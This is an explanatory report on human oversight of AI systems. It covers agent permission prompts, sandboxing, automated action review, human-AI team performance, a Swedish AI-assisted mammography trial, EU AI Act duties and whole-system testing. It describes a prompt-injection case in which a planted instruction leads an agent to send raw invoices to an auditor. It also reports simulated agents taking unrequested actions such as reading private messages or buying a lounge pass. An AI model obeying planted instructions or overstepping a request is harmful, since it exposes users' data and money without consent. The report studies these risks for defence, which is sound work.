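Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people review more carefully when an agent asks only about risky actions. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked about every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

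| Who decided | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model first, then user if flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules, then user if "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Fewer prompts saved some time but did not make people stricter. The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules group differed from the group that approved everything by a statistically reliable margin, though Yan recruited some of the rules group later without random assignment.

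The experiment was probably too short to test fatigue, because 18 prompts are far fewer than a developer may see in a day. The model also flagged all seven unrequested actions, but a real model might miss some. Some of those actions were helpful or harmless. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and it seems unfair to count this as a failure of oversight.

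Over longer sessions, an agent that asks for approval less often could let the user catch more dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, but does not test it on people. For a rough calculation using Anthropic's catch rates, suppose an agent takes 500 actions, ten of them dangerous. If it asks about all 500 and the user catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the user stops 0.5 on average. If a filter selects 40 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the user catches 17% of those eight, the user stops 1.4 on average. That is nearly three times as many, but more than eight dangerous actions still go ahead.

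Restricting an agent's environment reduces the number of permission prompts without relying on anyone's attention. A sandbox lets an agent work freely in a closed-off area but blocks access to other files and unapproved websites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A sandbox has to restrict both files and network access, because an agent with an open network connection could send out private files, and one that could change any file might escape the sandbox. These limits also reduce the harm from prompt injection.

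Some agent actions have to reach outside the sandbox, and automated review can handle most of those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Instead, a second agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user about the other three.

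The drop from 720 questions to three is large, but it does not show that the 713 approvals were right. In separate tests on artificial cases, the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond an agent's instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can mislead the reviewer and that it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. The coding tool Cursor had a similar reduction in interruptions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

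An agent can also learn when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser, to ask before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or buying something. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it asked in 91% of the test cases where it should have, and in 99.9% to 100% of critical ones such as payments. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, a "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Like steering-wheel sensing, this confirms that the user is present but not that they are paying attention.

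### What an approval prompt should show

The few questions that remain should show the user more than a bare command, because an action can look harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, so the user has to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

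Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions using four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
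| Same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt included a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor, with links to the recorded events so that the user could check this. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Spelling it out made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

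Using the detailed prompt for every action would be a poor choice. It took 17 seconds longer than the short one and prevented about 31 unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a user would spend about 15 extra hours reading for each unsafe approval prevented. If a filter raises the share to one in 20, the extra reading time falls to about 18 minutes. These estimates are rough, since people may pay less attention when unsafe requests are rarer than in the experiment, but they support saving the detailed prompt for actions that are likely to do harm or hard to undo.

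Asking people to approve a plan is another way to give them a request worth reading. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a plan instead of one for each step. The coding agent Devin adds a second checkpoint when its code is ready for review. A plan is easier to understand than a series of commands, but it can't cover an instruction the agent encounters midway through the work, such as the one planted among the invoices.

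Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make permission decisions. They recommend that permission prompts show whether an action is reversible. They also suggest letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. Otherwise, a user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may next have to refuse a request to empty it. A system should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may be approving requests out of fatigue. If the agent moves files to a recoverable bin instead of deleting them, it may not need to ask permission.

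## Do the measures work together?

An organisation that installs an error detector, trains its staff and redesigns their screens needs to know how many errors get past all three. Multiplying the results of separate tests can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose a model makes 300 errors in 10,000 cases. A detector flags 70% of them and staff correct those, which leaves 90. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors then leaves 36. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The calculation is:

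errors that pass = errors × (1 − share flagged) × (1 − share of unflagged errors the reviewer catches)

The 60% catch rate probably comes from a test on errors of every kind, but this reviewer has to find the ones that the detector missed. If those are also the most convincing errors, the reviewer might catch only 20% of them, which would leave 72, twice as many as expected.

Both percentages can be true of the same reviewer. Someone who catches 60% of all 300 errors catches 180. If 18 of those are among the 90 unflagged errors, the other 162 are among the 210 that the detector flags. The reviewer then mostly catches the same errors as the detector, much as different models tend to fail on the same hard questions. The detector is still worth having here, because the reviewer alone would miss 120 errors.

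Adding a layer can also change how well the others work. Reviewers may take the absence of a flag as approval and check less. They may also wrongly clear some of the flagged errors, and if they clear 10% of the 210, another 21 get through. But a detector can also help reviewers by singling out a few cases, which leaves more time for each.

### Does a person with AI do better than either alone?

The simplest combination is one person with one AI system. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 74 papers covering 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

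On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For creation tasks, such as writing a text, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Results differed even more depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

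In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so the result depended on whether that person could tell when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at this. They cite a study that used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
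| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People came close to that limit with the birds. The reviews also left plenty of room to improve on the AI, but people were right only 55% of the time, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

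Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The two analyses have almost no studies in common.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results comparing the pair with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results comparing the pair with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
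| Pair against people alone (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two (g, 95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The confidence intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but generative AI has evidently not removed it. Fewer than one in ten results included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest could show that AI helped people, but not that the AI would have done better without them. The 2026 figures may also contain extraction errors, because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

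Pairs did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the task this way. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, but perhaps only because people accepted more advice from a system that was usually right. Both findings are correlations across experiments that differed in many other ways.

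In medicine, people using an AI system can perform worse than the system alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger one would not necessarily help, because these physicians already had access to better answers than their own.

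Adding a person who can overrule the AI is not enough. Designers also have to decide which part of the work that person will do. The AI's higher average score does not by itself justify removing the physician, because the average counts harmless and fatal errors equally and the AI's lead may disappear when its inputs change.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening in Sweden provides a test of a complete workflow. In the standard procedure, two radiologists examine each woman's X-rays. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared this with AI-supported screening in a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the AI-supported version:

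1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience may read alone.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images.
4. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then turns on marks that show where the AI found something suspicious.
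5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for further tests or refers the case to a meeting of two radiologists. The instructions are to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

The table combines the final results with earlier ones from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

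| Result | With AI | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

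In one trial, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than screening without AI, with 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was lower with AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

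The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. By these rates, about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. Many of the others might have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

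Several features of the workflow may explain the result. The AI directed the second reader to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in the group with a score of 10. If the same was true here, radiologists found cancer in roughly one in 18 examinations in this group, compared with one in 160 overall. Radiologists who know this have good reason to look closely, and people are better at detecting signals that occur more often.

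Radiologists also looked at the images before they saw the AI's marks, which may have protected them from following a wrong mark. About 70% of examinations had no marks, so there were fewer false marks to distract them. The instruction to recall women at the highest risk may have stopped some radiologists from dismissing a correct warning. They could settle doubtful cases in the meetings.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of any of these features, because the women in the AI group received all of them together. Radiologists also knew which group they were reading for and might have read more carefully when using the AI. All 16 worked at one centre, with one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. A hospital that buys the same software but shows the marks immediately would be using an untested workflow.

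Complacency would be most dangerous in the low-risk group. On the same assumption, a radiologist would find a cancer in only about one in 1,200 examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Given the overall results, a large increase in missed cancers during the trial is unlikely, but radiologists could still become less attentive after years of reading examinations the AI has rated low risk.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a study of a different workflow, in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a case to a meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. This prevents the AI from influencing the first two readings, but radiologists still have to do both.

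### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets duties on staff knowledge, human oversight and system robustness. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened the duty on staff knowledge and postponed the other two.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act used to require providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them, to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and states that these organisations need not guarantee any specific level. Legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. The measures have to take account of what staff already know and how they will use the system, but employers do not have to show that training makes anyone better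 at catching errors.

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Their wording has not changed, and they take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

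*Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text and sets out the duties in detail. The table compares these duties and Article 4 with what a test of the model alone can show.

| Article | Main duty | What a test of the model can show | What requires a test with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, AI literacy | Support the development of staff's AI literacy | Which errors training should cover | Whether staff handle those errors better after training |
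| 14, human oversight | Design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it | Whether the override and stop functions work | Whether people notice errors and override the right outputs |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | Clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under stated attacks | Errors that arise from the way people use the system |

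*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) illustrates the limits of testing a model alone. On 115,973 cases, an AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%. These figures help in deciding whether to try the system, but they do not show how many of the AI's extra cancer detections radiologists would accept or how many of its extra false alarms they would reject.

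Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak standard, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when they received some flawed recommendations. Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. But Article 9 requires providers to consider how their safety measures interact, and to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A provider could reasonably set one of those thresholds for the errors the operator misses, as well as for the errors the model makes.

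Providers can't fully run such a test alone, because the operators work for the deployer. *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 26, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties would give a deployer some of the records it needs for the test, but it can't tell from a log of accepted outputs which ones were wrong.

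### Testing the whole system

A hospital, bank or other deployer could test the model, the operators and the interface together as follows:

1. Set the limits before the test begins. They should cover wrong outputs that operators accept, correct outputs that they reject, and the time taken. The Swedish researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women, and checked this after enrolling 80,000.
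2. Test the model and any error detector on recent local cases, including unfamiliar inputs and, where someone might attack the system, adaptive attacks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model already in hospital use that had an AUROC of only 0.63 in an independent test. Keep a list of the errors that the detector misses.
3. Have operators work on the same cases with and without the AI, in random order, and compare both results with the AI alone. This shows whether the pair beats each of its members. Use the screen, workload and time limits that operators will have in practice.
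4. Test the remedies separately and together. For example, randomly assign operators to extra training, a new warning display, both or neither. If training alone prevents ten wrong decisions per 1,000 cases and the display alone prevents ten, the two together might prevent 20, or only 12 if they help with the same errors.
5. Plant errors in these cases, including ones from the list in step 2. Count separately how many flagged and unflagged errors operators catch, and weight the results by how common each kind is in real use.
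6. Make the safeguards fail on purpose. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends making a model fail through a simulated attack to check that its monitor notices. A deployer can also switch off the detector without warning in a simulation and see whether operators notice that the flags have stopped.
7. Introduce the system for a randomly chosen share of real cases and keep the old procedure for the rest. Stop if the results cross a limit from step 1.
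8. Continue checking after the system is in general use. Run a reliance drill with a few planted errors each month, and have specialists re-examine a random sample of accepted outputs. Repeat the relevant tests after a change to the model, screen or workload.

Staff questionnaires cannot replace these measurements because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, people's stated trust in a system doesn't show whether they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice.

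Random checks and planted errors are both necessary because each can reveal problems that the other is likely to miss. In the example with 300 errors, suppose specialists re-examine 500 of the unflagged outputs that the reviewer accepted. They would expect to find about two errors if 36 had got through and about four if 72 had, which is too small a difference to tell the two situations apart. If the supervisor instead plants 100 errors of the kind the detector misses, a reviewer who catches 60% of them will be easy to distinguish from one who catches 20%. Random checks are still needed because they can find some kinds of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

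Some outcomes take years to measure. Soon after screening, the Swedish researchers could report the extra cancers it had found, but they had to wait at least two years to count the cancers it had missed. A deployer should therefore decide at the start which later outcomes to collect, such as confirmed diagnoses or unpaid loans, and keep the records that link each outcome to the AI's output and the operator's decision.
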